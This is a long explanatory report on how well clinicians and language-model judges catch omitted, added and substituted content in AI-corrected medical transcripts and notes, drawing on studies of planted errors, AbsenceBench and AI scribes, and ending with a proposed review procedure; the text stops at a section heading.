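| Error in the corrected text | Corrected text only | Raw transcript as well | Audio as well | Memory of the visit |
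|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more fine" left in place | Odd words | Odd words, but no difference | Speaker says "morphine" | Odd words |
| Pulse 121 instead of 112 | Nothing odd | Numbers differ | Speaker says "112" | Hard to remember |
| "intravenous" added | Odd for a patient at home | Extra word | Nobody says it | Easy if the patient takes tablets |
| "of wine" dropped | A gap in the sense | Missing words | Speaker says "of wine" | Fairly easy |
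| Whole remark about wine dropped | Nothing odd | Missing remark | Speaker makes the remark | Only if the reader thinks of it |

A reader who sees only the corrected text has to rely on sense and clinical knowledge to spot errors. A doctor may question daily intravenous morphine for someone living at home, but it would look ordinary in a hospital inpatient's notes.

Comparing the corrected text with the raw transcript shows every change the corrector made, so a changed number is as easy to find as a dropped phrase. The comparison doesn't reveal propagated errors. If the recogniser itself had dropped "of wine", the phrase would be missing from both texts. The comparison also doesn't show which version is right, and the corrector's good repairs appear alongside its mistakes.

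A reader can settle all five cases by listening to the whole recording while following the text. They would hear "of wine", for example, and notice that it is missing from the text. If they replay only the doubtful passages, they will probably miss a dropped remark, because no doubtful word marks where it was.

Memory helps doctors catch some errors more than others. A doctor probably remembers that the patient takes tablets and may remember the wine, but few would remember a pulse of 112, so a plausible substitution may be the hardest error for them to catch. Memory also fades before doctors sign. In the 2018 dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, physicians signed notes a median of 23 hours and an average of about four and a half days after the edited text came back, and one note was signed after 146 days.

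### Planted errors in messages to patients

The study that researchers cite against a difference is by Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the design. Each physician reviewed and edited 18 drafts in a simulated exercise, and four of the drafts contained a serious error:

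- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

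Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) read these results as showing that physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. They contrast this with language models, which do much worse on omissions when they check clinical notes. They say the comparison with humans is only indicative, because the task and the texts were different.

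A test with four errors and 20 physicians is too small to rule out a sizeable gap between the kinds of error. Five of the physicians (25%) noticed the problem in the message about the child, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The drafts also differed in subject and difficulty, so a difference between two drafts could come from the medicine involved rather than the kind of error.

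The omissions also differed from those in a corrected transcript. The two replies about medical emergencies left out a warning that the patient's symptoms called for, and a physician had to diagnose the emergency to notice. Noticing that a transcript has lost "of wine" requires no diagnosis, but the reviewer needs some sign that the patient said more. None of the four errors was an invented drug or symptom, so the study provides no evidence about insertions of that sort.

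The overall miss rate probably applies to corrected transcripts better than the comparison between kinds of error does. After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. Readers of corrected transcripts are in a similar position, since a good corrector leaves many transcripts with no serious error. Lower vigilance would make them miss wrong words as well as additions and omissions.

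### Planted errors in radiology reports

A larger set of judgements comes from Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. Twelve radiologists in China each checked 100 emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors, 64 in all. The researchers mainly wanted to compare the radiologists with a language model, but they also published each radiologist's results by type of error. These add up to the following totals.

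| Readers | Omissions caught | Insertions and substitutions caught | Left–right swaps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 senior radiologists | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) | 63 of 72 (88%) |
| 4 attending radiologists | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) | 54 of 72 (75%) |
| 4 residents (trainees) | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) | 41 of 72 (57%) |
| All 12 | 89 of 144 (62%) | 60 of 96 (63%) | 158 of 216 (73%) |

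The radiologists caught omissions about as often as errors in the middle column. They caught a larger share of wrong-word errors that swapped left and right or similar directions. Experience made a bigger difference than the kind of error, since senior radiologists caught 75% of the omissions and residents caught 44%.

The middle column can't show whether readers miss added words more often than wrong ones, because the study's "insertion" category includes both added words and substitutions such as "abnormal" for "normal". The 144 judgements about omissions come from just 12 planted omissions, which all the readers saw, so one or two unusually easy ones could shift the result. The paper's figures for individual readers don't all agree, but the discrepancies are too small to change the comparison much.

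Readers can also check one part of a radiology report against another, because the report describes the findings and then gives an impression, or conclusion. If fluid in the sinuses is listed in the findings but the impression is that the study is normal, the reader can see that something is missing. Readers can catch a swapped left and right in the same way if the two parts disagree. A consultation transcript has no second part that repeats its content, although a patient may mention the same drug twice.

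Other radiology studies confirm that specialists miss errors, but they don't show which kinds. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a test in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of planted errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists correctly identified 67%, 53% and 45% of 335 errors that had occurred in real reports. The second test was stricter because the radiologists also had to categorise each error correctly. Still, the lower figures suggest that tests with planted errors may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

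### Omissions with the source text alongside

Reviewers can miss omissions even when they have the full source. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested software that flags possible errors in medical summaries written by a language model. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians who had the source and the summary but no flags found 50.4% of the omissions.

Finding an omission in a summary takes more judgement than finding one in a corrected transcript, because the clinicians had to decide whether each missing sentence was important enough to include. A reader comparing a raw transcript with its corrected version only has to notice that the wording differs. The 50.4% figure is therefore a reason not to assume that reviewers will catch omissions just because they have the source, but it can't be used to estimate how often they catch them in corrected transcripts. It also covers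 only omissions, so it doesn't show that other errors are easier to find.

### Errors left after professional editing

Zhou and colleagues' error counts for the 217 dictated notes allow a rough comparison of how easily people notice different errors, though that wasn't the study's purpose. The table gives the number of errors in the recogniser's text, after the transcriptionist's editing, and after the physician's signature. "Wrong words" combines all the subtypes of substitution, from sound-alikes to misspellings.

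| Notes | Wrong words | Omissions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 1,118 → 60 → 49 | 1,395 → 87 → 74 | 1,031 → 36 → 29 |
| Office notes | 924 → 61 → 19 | 875 → 39 → 16 | 549 → 26 → 17 |
| Operative notes | 440 → 50 → 31 | 559 → 48 → 43 | 620 → 37 → 35 |
| All notes | 2,482 → 171 → 99 | 2,829 → 174 → 133 | 2,200 → 99 → 81 |

(The paper gives two totals for edited office notes. These counts match the one that fits its overall figure.)

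The transcriptionists reduced omissions least in discharge summaries, but wrong words least in office and operative notes. In discharge summaries, they left 6.2% as many omissions as the recogniser had made, 5.4% as many wrong words and 3.5% as many insertions. In office notes, the figures were 4.5% for omissions, 6.6% for wrong words and 4.7% for insertions. In operative notes, they were 8.6% for omissions, 11.4% for wrong words and 6.0% for insertions.

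After editing, the notes had 6.9% as many wrong words as before, 6.2% as many omissions and 4.5% as many additions. Overall, editing therefore reduced additions and omissions by at least as large a share as wrong words. But the transcriptionists worked from the recordings, which should make missing words easiest to notice.

Editors can add errors of their own, so these percentages aren't true miss rates. One transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him", which counts as a wrong word that the recogniser never produced. Transcriptionists also made stylistic changes to 180 of the 217 notes, and any of those edits could have dropped or added a word by accident. A transcriptionist who fixed ten omissions and created two would have the same net result as one who fixed eight and created none.

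### What the physicians fixed

The physicians then reviewed the edited notes, apparently from the text and their own memory, since the paper doesn't describe them replaying the recordings. Between editing and signing, wrong words fell by 42%, from 171 to 99, while omissions fell by 24% and insertions by 18%. This is what we would expect if reviewers without the audio miss omissions and insertions more often than wrong words.

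The pattern comes mostly from operative notes and office notes. In operative notes, the physicians removed 38% of the wrong words but only 10% of the omissions and 5% of the insertions. In office notes, the figures were 69%, 59% and 35%. In discharge summaries, all three kinds of error fell by 15% to 19%.

Besides proofreading, the physicians added information to 59 notes and removed information from 37. Deleting a sentence removes any error in it, even if the physician didn't notice the error. Errors also cluster within notes, so a few careful physicians could account for much of the difference.

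Some of the wrong words were typing mistakes that leave an obviously odd word, so they were probably easy to spot. Errors in numbers, which the researchers counted separately, often look plausible, and they fell only from 12 to 10. That is too few cases to prove much, but it fits the idea that physicians notice errors that look odd, whatever their type.

Even an obvious gap can get past a reviewer. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word in the recording, they typed question marks and left a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians may not have read the notes, or may have seen the marks and not had time to deal with them. A signed note also described a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass", a wrong word that should have looked odd.

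Whether reviewers catch an error may depend on its subject as well as its form. The recogniser made 45 errors in physical examination findings, which include values such as temperature. Fifteen remained after editing, and all 15 were still there after signing. Medication errors were corrected far more often, falling from 186 to 15 after editing and to 6 after signing. But 14 of the 15 remaining examination errors were in discharge summaries, and one or two bad notes could have contained most of them.

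These findings come from the output of a 2016 speech recogniser, which often wrote nonsense. A language model's errors are more likely to read well, so a clinician reading a corrected transcript has fewer odd words to signal a mistake than these physicians did. Most users of correctors also have no professional transcriptionist to check the text before they see it.

### Physicians rating their own notes

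In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at a Californian health system tried a program that drafts notes from recorded visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them to rate a sample of the drafts from their own patients' visits, usually on the same day. In 356 drafts, they reported these problems:

| Problem | Drafts affected | Rated a serious risk if uncorrected |
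|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (content nobody discussed) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (real content, inaccurate or wrongly attributed) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |

One draft wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone, which doctors often prescribe for opioid addiction. The published counts appear to leave out errors that physicians rated as negligible, including one in which the draft added advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

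Physicians in this pilot reported omissions more often than any other problem, so they can notice them. But nobody compared the drafts with recordings to find the errors the physicians missed, so we can't tell how easy omissions are to notice. The physicians reported hallucinations in 41 drafts and omissions in 64. If they caught every draft with a hallucination but only half of those with an omission, 128 drafts actually had omissions. If they caught every draft with an omission but only half of those with a hallucination, 82 drafts had hallucinations, and hallucinations were the more common problem.

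The survey also asked about each problem separately, including whether the draft left out anything the physician would have written. A clinician signing notes at the end of a clinic usually has no such prompt. Of the 960 drafts with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. That figure doesn't measure careless review, because some of those drafts may have needed no changes. But the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so the physicians had either very different habits or very different standards for a finished note.

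### Noticing what is not there

Psychologists have better evidence that absence is hard to notice, though it comes from simpler tasks. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, found that people are slower and less confident when they report that a visual stimulus is absent than when they report that one is present. People's confidence is also a poorer guide to whether they are right when they report absence.

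Mazor and colleagues explain this by the extra step needed to judge that something is absent. People can see that something is there, but they can conclude that it is missing only by reasoning that they would have noticed it. Mazor and colleagues also describe a general difficulty in forming associations with absence. A well-known form of this is the feature-positive effect, in which people and animals learn more easily when the signal is the presence of a feature than when it is the feature's absence.

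The explanation applies to transcripts more readily than the experiments do. A reader who expects every prescription to have a dose will notice a missing one, but may have no reason to expect a remark about wine. This suggests that omissions should be hard to notice when nothing in the text calls for the missing words, and much easier when the grammar or a standard format does.

*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a study of how people judge products, explains that people are usually insensitive to missing information unless something alerts them to it. One way to alert them is to have them rate every attribute of a product, including those left out of its description. A question about alcohol might similarly alert someone checking a transcript that a mention of it is missing, but shoppers aren't clinicians and the study didn't involve proofreading.

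Reading experiments come closer to the task. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* describes earlier work by Staub and colleagues, who showed that readers often overlook a missing or repeated "of" or "to". When readers didn't notice the error, their eye movements weren't disrupted either. One explanation is that readers repair the text without realising it, by inferring what the writer probably meant. The same noisy-channel reasoning explains why a corrector changes unusual phrases, and it means a reader may mentally restore a word missing from the record.

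The result covers both an omission and an insertion, since a repeated word is an extra one. But a missing "of" rarely changes a sentence's meaning. Readers might pay more attention to "no" or "PRN", because adding or dropping "no" can reverse a finding and dropping "PRN" can make an optional dose regular. These experiments don't show whether they do.

Readers overlook wrong words as well. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, mismatched subjects and verbs disrupted readers' eye movements only when the readers recognised the mistake. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, readers underlined naturally occurring errors, and their attention varied with the type of error. Neither paper compares a plausible wrong number with an added drug or a dropped symptom. A mismatched verb also breaks a rule that the reader knows, which a wrong but plausible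 pulse of 121 does not.

### A fair comparison

An experiment on corrected transcripts would have to show reviewers the same consultation with a plausible substitution, an insertion or an omission in the same passage, after clinicians had judged that all three could do similar harm. Some reviewers would get only the corrected text, while others would also get the raw transcript or the audio. The experiment would also include error-free transcripts to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged every sentence would catch every error.

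Such a study would also need to be much larger than those done so far. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% detection rate from a 40% one, it would need about 350 independent judgements for each kind of error. Biro and colleagues had 20 physicians review four errors each, for a total of 80 judgements.

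## Can a second language model find what was added or dropped?

A second language model can find some of these errors, but it is better at finding additions than omissions. A model used this way, called an LLM judge, compares a text with its source and flags any errors. In a 2026 test on clinical notes, judges given the transcript usually rated a note lower when it contained added or altered content, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. Studies of human reviewers have not found a consistent gap of this kind. The test results apply only partly to corrected transcripts, which are easier than notes to compare with their source.

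### Missing lines in poems and code

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from the software site GitHub. The task requires no judgement about what matters, and the researchers point out that a simple program could solve it.

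The answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were actually missing, so a model can't score well by listing every line. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

Three of the models also tried the opposite task, with lines added to the copy instead of removed.

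| Model | Poems, lines added | Poems, lines removed | Code, lines added | Code, lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 73.5% | 97.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5% | 30.2% | 92.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5% | 32.8% | 86.2% | 29.0% |

Scores were on average 56.9 percentage points lower for removed lines than for added ones. That probably exaggerates the difference between omissions and additions, because the added lines were about Harry Potter characters and the prompt mentioned this. Such a line is far easier to spot in a poem than an extra drug in a list of medicines.

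When the model can see both documents, finding a line missing from the copy is also the same task as finding an extra line in the original. Fu and colleagues did not add lines that suit the poem, or ask the model which lines in the original have no match in the copy. Either change would have made the comparison fairer.

They suggest that missing lines are hard to find because of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on relevant words elsewhere in the text. A model can attend to an added line, but a missing line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, they marked every gap with the words "missing line". The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

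The improvement fits the attention explanation, but the markers also showed the models where to look, which would help whatever the cause. A judge reading a clinical note can't be given these markers, because marking a gap requires knowing where it is. But software could add them to a corrected transcript by aligning it with the raw one.

The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because several neighbouring omissions are easier to list than isolated ones. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), which tests models on prose with whole sentences removed, also describes scattered single deletions as hard to find and large gaps as easy. Omissions would therefore be harder to find in a transcript if the corrector had dropped single remarks in scattered places.

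### Scores of newer models

The 2025 models still lead the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, but other researchers have tested newer ones. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI tests reproducible, reports results for Claude 4 Sonnet on 3,278 of the benchmark's documents. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 23% or 45% on code, depending on the prompt.

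The low scores on code came mostly from false alarms. Claude 4 Sonnet found 93% of the missing lines with one prompt and more than 99% with the other. But it listed an average of 26 or 13 lines per document, depending on the prompt, when fewer than four were missing.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. In the first full run, Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 59% and 71% overall with the two prompts. The researchers then split the work into smaller batches, added checks and repeated some batches. Still, the final results suggest that a model can find nearly all simple deletions if the developer sets up the task carefully.

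*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how stray spaces inside words, as in "int er nation al", affect how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku find removed and added lines in contracts, code and maths problems. A moderate number of stray spaces hurt accuracy more than an extreme number, and this effect was stronger for removed lines than for added ones. A raw transcript may also contain split words, such as "more fine" for "morphine", but even the mildest test condition put a space in a tenth of the positions inside words, much more than a speech recogniser normally would.

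Models have more trouble when they must think of the missing items themselves. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with planted errors. On lists for which the researchers knew every correct answer, it caught wrongly included items 28 percentage points more often than its false alarms would explain. For missing items, the difference was only four points, which could be chance. The raw detection rates for the two kinds of error were much closer, because the model often proposed extra items for lists that were already complete.

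### Missing facts in clinical notes

A judge can't check a clinical note against the transcript line by line, because the note rewords and condenses the conversation. Fox and colleagues tested judges on this task with 500 pairs of notes from acted, simulated or scripted consultations. One note in each pair was correct, and the other was the same except for a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

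The researchers audited 98 clinicians' notes from public collections, and every one differed from its transcript in at least one important way. The notes couldn't serve as the correct versions unedited, so the researchers had language models list the facts in each transcript, checked the lists and repaired the notes to match.

They then tried eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, in which case they averaged the eight answers after trimming the extremes.

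The third and fourth columns below show how often the judge rated the flawed note lower than its correct twin, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses, or gives every note the same rating, scores 0.5. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note on its own, which matters more in practice because a clinic has no correct twin to compare it with. The results cover 495 of the pairs.

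| Judge checks | Answer | Added or altered fact | Missing fact | Flagged, fact missing | Flagged, note correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
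| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The best result for missing facts, 0.634, is well below the worst for added or altered facts, 0.792. None of the designs is useful for finding omissions in individual notes. The two that flagged about 40% of the notes with a missing fact also flagged nearly a third of the correct notes.

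The table combines 95 additions and 107 alterations into one added-or-altered group. It shows that judges detect wrong content better than missing content, but not whether they detect an added drug as easily as a changed dose.

The judges in this comparison also ran with reasoning switched off and an answer limit of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which the researchers chose to match the cost and speed of everyday use. On a subset of 151 pairs, high reasoning effort and a larger limit raised one judge's result for missing facts from 0.570 to 0.670. The gap did not close, because results for added and altered facts improved too, although the subset had only 20 such pairs.

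The main results come from a single GPT model. Fox and colleagues also ran two of the designs on a Gemini model, where they scored 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered facts, and 0.55 and 0.68 for missing ones. But the Gemini model was better with single notes, where one design flagged about a fifth of the notes with a missing fact and fewer than 4% of the correct ones.

### A benchmark with only substitutions

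Because Fox and colleagues planted the errors themselves, they also tested their best judge on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. Each text has one error or none, and all five types of error are substitutions. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 10% of the error-free texts, the judge caught 51.3% of the errors. It had no transcript to compare the text with, so it had to rely on medical knowledge and the text itself.

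A good score on MEDEC is therefore evidence that a model detects wrong content, but not that it would detect a dropped remark or an added drug. Developers who use MEDEC to choose a model to judge corrected transcripts would need to test separately for omissions and additions.

A comparison on MEDEC did show the effect of asking about omissions. The researchers tested two prompts that differed only in whether they also told the judge to check for completeness. With that instruction, the judge flagged 97% of the texts with errors instead of 88%, but also 73% of the error-free texts instead of 53%. MEDEC has no omissions, so the instruction only made the judge flag more texts.

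### Listing the facts first

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues got better results from two methods that replaced it with a series of questions about whether particular facts were present.

One was a pipeline in which a model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removed unsupported or repeated facts and graded the rest by clinical importance. The judge then checked whether each fact was in the note, and the system flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes that were missing a fact (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 correct notes (2.7%).

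The other was a single prompt, written by an optimisation program that repeatedly revises prompts and keeps the ones that score better. This prompt also tells the model to list the facts and check each one, and it works well only with a high reasoning budget. The researchers ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10. They caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes. This method cost about five cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

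Suppose that 100 notes in a batch of 1,000 lack a fact and the other 900 are correct. At these rates, the pipeline would flag 25 of the flawed notes and 24 correct ones. The single prompt would flag 37 flawed notes and 56 correct ones. The yes/no judge that checks accuracy and completeness eight times would flag 42 flawed notes, but also 289 correct ones. All three would miss more than half of the flawed notes.

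A list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. Giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list, but still asking for one overall score, raised its result for missing facts from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline that checked each fact separately reached 0.786.

How the system combines those answers also matters. A note had about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact barely changed the share that were present. Flagging notes by that share caught 7.6% of the omissions in a test subset. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same answers and the same rate of false alarms.

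The pipeline is weak at detecting added content because an invented drug doesn't remove any of the listed facts. It scored 0.661 on added or altered facts, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt. A clinic that used the pipeline would need a second judge to look for additions.

### Facts that appear twice

Both methods fail when the missing fact also appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose a note records a positive Murphy's sign (a pain response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder) in both the examination and the diagnosis. If the examination entry disappears, a judge that checks for the fact will still find it in the diagnosis.

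The test included 57 omissions of this kind. The pipeline flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, which is close to its false-alarm rate, but it caught 53.3% of the omissions that left no trace of the fact.

About a third of the facts in the correct notes appeared more than once. Omitting one mention of a repeated fact loses the least information, because someone who reads the whole note can often still find it. But the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, so someone who read only the examination section would miss it.

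### How far to trust these rates

The rates changed sharply when Fox and colleagues tested both methods on notes from commercial AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Real notes leave out more facts, so both methods had more to flag. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed error.

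The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject, since they work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They designed the pipeline they recommend. A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. The researchers have released the note pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can check the main results.

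The pipeline may also have had an advantage because the researchers built the test notes in a similar way, by listing the facts in each transcript. But a simpler fact-checking method with different prompts ranked the notes about as well, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on that similarity alone.

### From notes to corrected transcripts

A corrected transcript is easier to judge in one respect, because it should follow the raw transcript almost word for word. Ordinary software can list every difference between the two, including every dropped word.

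A stricter rule might also work better on transcripts. The pipeline ignores missing facts below the critical grade because good notes often omit them. When Fox and colleagues also counted missing facts of the next grade, they caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the correct notes. A correct transcript leaves out none of these facts, so the stricter rule might cause fewer false alarms there, although Fox and colleagues did not test this.

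Finding changes is easier than deciding which ones are mistakes. Suppose the raw transcript has "more fine ten milligrams daily" and the corrector returns "intravenous morphine ten milligrams daily". "Morphine" repairs "more fine", but "intravenous" is an addition. A judge model that requires an exact match would flag both words, and one that accepts anything medically plausible might flag neither.

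Without the audio, the judge also has only the evidence the corrector had, so it may approve the corrector's mistakes, such as changing "no known allergies" to the more common "no known drug allergies". Fox and colleagues could treat their transcripts as correct, but a raw transcript contains the recogniser's mistakes, which a judge could take for the speaker's words.

A judge can also miss errors when it checks the final note against the corrected transcript. If the corrector adds ibuprofen to the transcript and the note lists ibuprofen, the two match, so the comparison does not reveal the error.

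Repeated facts could cause trouble in transcripts as well. A patient might mention "half a bottle of wine most nights" and later refer to "the wine". If the corrector drops the first remark, a judge that checks only whether the patient drinks wine will find the second and pass the transcript, even though the amount is missing.

### An interpreter's errors in AI-written notes

If an error gets past the judge, the model that drafts the note may repeat it or leave it out. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with human errors. In five staged consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver and an English-speaking clinician, the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. Two commercial AI scribes then wrote notes from the recordings. The table shows how many of the mistakes reached the notes.

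| Interpreter's error | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitution | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Addition | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The scribes repeated omissions most often and additions least often, but there were too few errors to establish a difference. With only four additions, the true rate at which each scribe repeats them could be anywhere from about 5% to 70%. Both scribes also repeated more of the interpreter's errors in patients' or caregivers' speech than in clinicians' speech. Scribe A repeated eight of the ten errors in patients' or caregivers' speech and three of the ten in clinicians' speech, while scribe B repeated all ten and two of ten.

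The recordings contained both the original words and the interpretation, and the scribes sometimes used the original. The interpreter left out one caregiver's description of a yellow crust on a child's rash, but scribe A included it in the note. When the interpreter changed a Tylenol dose from every six hours to every four, both notes had the correct six hours. Neither note mentioned the lemon that the interpreter had added to a clinician's advice about honey.

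An omission could also lead to a false statement. A clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools, although the patient never heard that part of the question. Rabotin and colleagues counted such false denials as repeated omissions. Without them, the totals for omissions fall to four of nine for scribe A and six of nine for scribe B.

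The researchers did not ask the scribes to look for errors. They ran the test in August 2025, so current products may behave differently. The scribes could also use the original speech, which a note-drafting model usually lacks when it works from a corrected transcript.

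## How should a corrected clinical record be reviewed?

A review should start from a list of every change the corrector made, and someone should play back the recording wherever a change involves a drug, a dose or other high-risk content. The review also needs a separate check for the recogniser's own mistakes, because a list of changes doesn't show them. This procedure is a proposal based on the errors researchers have found so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

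### Comparing the raw and corrected transcripts

Ordinary software can list the words that were added or removed by aligning the raw and corrected transcripts, much as a word processor tracks changes. It finds removed words as easily as added ones, unlike a language model acting as a judge.

The software has to compare the final record with the recogniser's original output, because a model that also repairs punctuation or labels speakers, as in the study of Nigerian consultations, could change a drug name at those stages too. The software should also compare the speaker labels. If the label on "I stopped the tablets last week" changes from patient to doctor, the meaning changes although every word stays the same.

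The list of changes doesn't show which ones are wrong. In the surgical study by O'Kane and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly changed "flucocytosine" to "flucloxacillin" and wrongly changed "malformation" to "malignant". Both would appear on the list as one medical word replaced by another. The list also doesn't include words that the recogniser missed, since they are in neither transcript.

### How many changes are there to check?

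The surgical study gives a rough idea of the work. When GPT-5 corrected the 100 transcripts, the total number of errors, including trivial ones, fell from 2,811 to 1,248:

(2,811 − 1,248) ÷ 100 = 15.6 errors removed per transcript

A reviewer would therefore have at least about 16 changes to check in the average 329-word report. GPT-5 introduced four clinically significant errors in the whole set, so a reviewer who checked every change would see about 390 repairs for each such error.

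This calculation assumes that GPT-5 made a separate change for each error it removed. If one change repaired a garbled phrase that the researchers had scored as three errors, a reviewer would have fewer places to check. But the calculation leaves out some changes the reviewer would have to check. The totals are net, so each new error cancels out one repair and neither is counted. Changes from one wrong word to another don't affect the totals either.

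At an assumed ten seconds per check, 16 checks would take 2 minutes 40 seconds. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully after finding nothing wrong in hundreds of changes, as Biro and colleagues suspected of physicians who edited AI-drafted messages.

The list of changes also leaves out any error that GPT-5 did not change. Of the 42 clinically significant errors that remained after correction, 38 came from the recogniser, and GPT-5 probably left many of them as they were. A reviewer who checked every change perfectly might therefore catch little more than the four new errors.

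### Sorting the changes by risk

The following procedure concentrates on the changes most likely to cause harm and adds a check for errors the corrector left alone.

1. Keep the recording, the raw transcript and the corrected transcript until the review is finished.
2. List every difference between the two transcripts. Treat each replacement as a removal and an addition.
3. Set aside changes that affect only spacing, punctuation or capitals, along with deleted fillers and repetitions.
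4. Play back the recording for every change that adds or removes a drug, dose, route, frequency, substance-use term or measurement. Do the same for diagnoses, negations, left and right, and any remark that has disappeared completely.
5. Play back the other drug names, doses and measurements too, even though the corrector didn't change them.
6. Keep what the speaker said. If the recording is unclear, mark the passage as doubtful and ask the patient or the clinician.

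Some sounds that look like fillers are answers. O'Kane and colleagues point out in their review that "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" can mean yes and no, and that recognisers often get them wrong or leave them out. The software should therefore keep these sounds on the list.

The categories in step 4 have to go beyond drugs and measurements. The change from "malformation" to "malignant" involves neither, so a narrower rule would have missed one of the four clinically significant errors that GPT-5 introduced. The categories also need to include negations. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports a case collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. An AI scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was wrongly told that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple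 sclerosis. Stanciuc doesn't establish whether a corrector was involved.

O'Kane and colleagues recommend a similar checklist for surgeons, covering medications, doses and units, laboratory values, procedures and laterality (left or right). They compare it to the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which surgical teams use to prevent rare but serious failures. They didn't test whether a checklist helps people find errors in transcripts.

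### The morphine example

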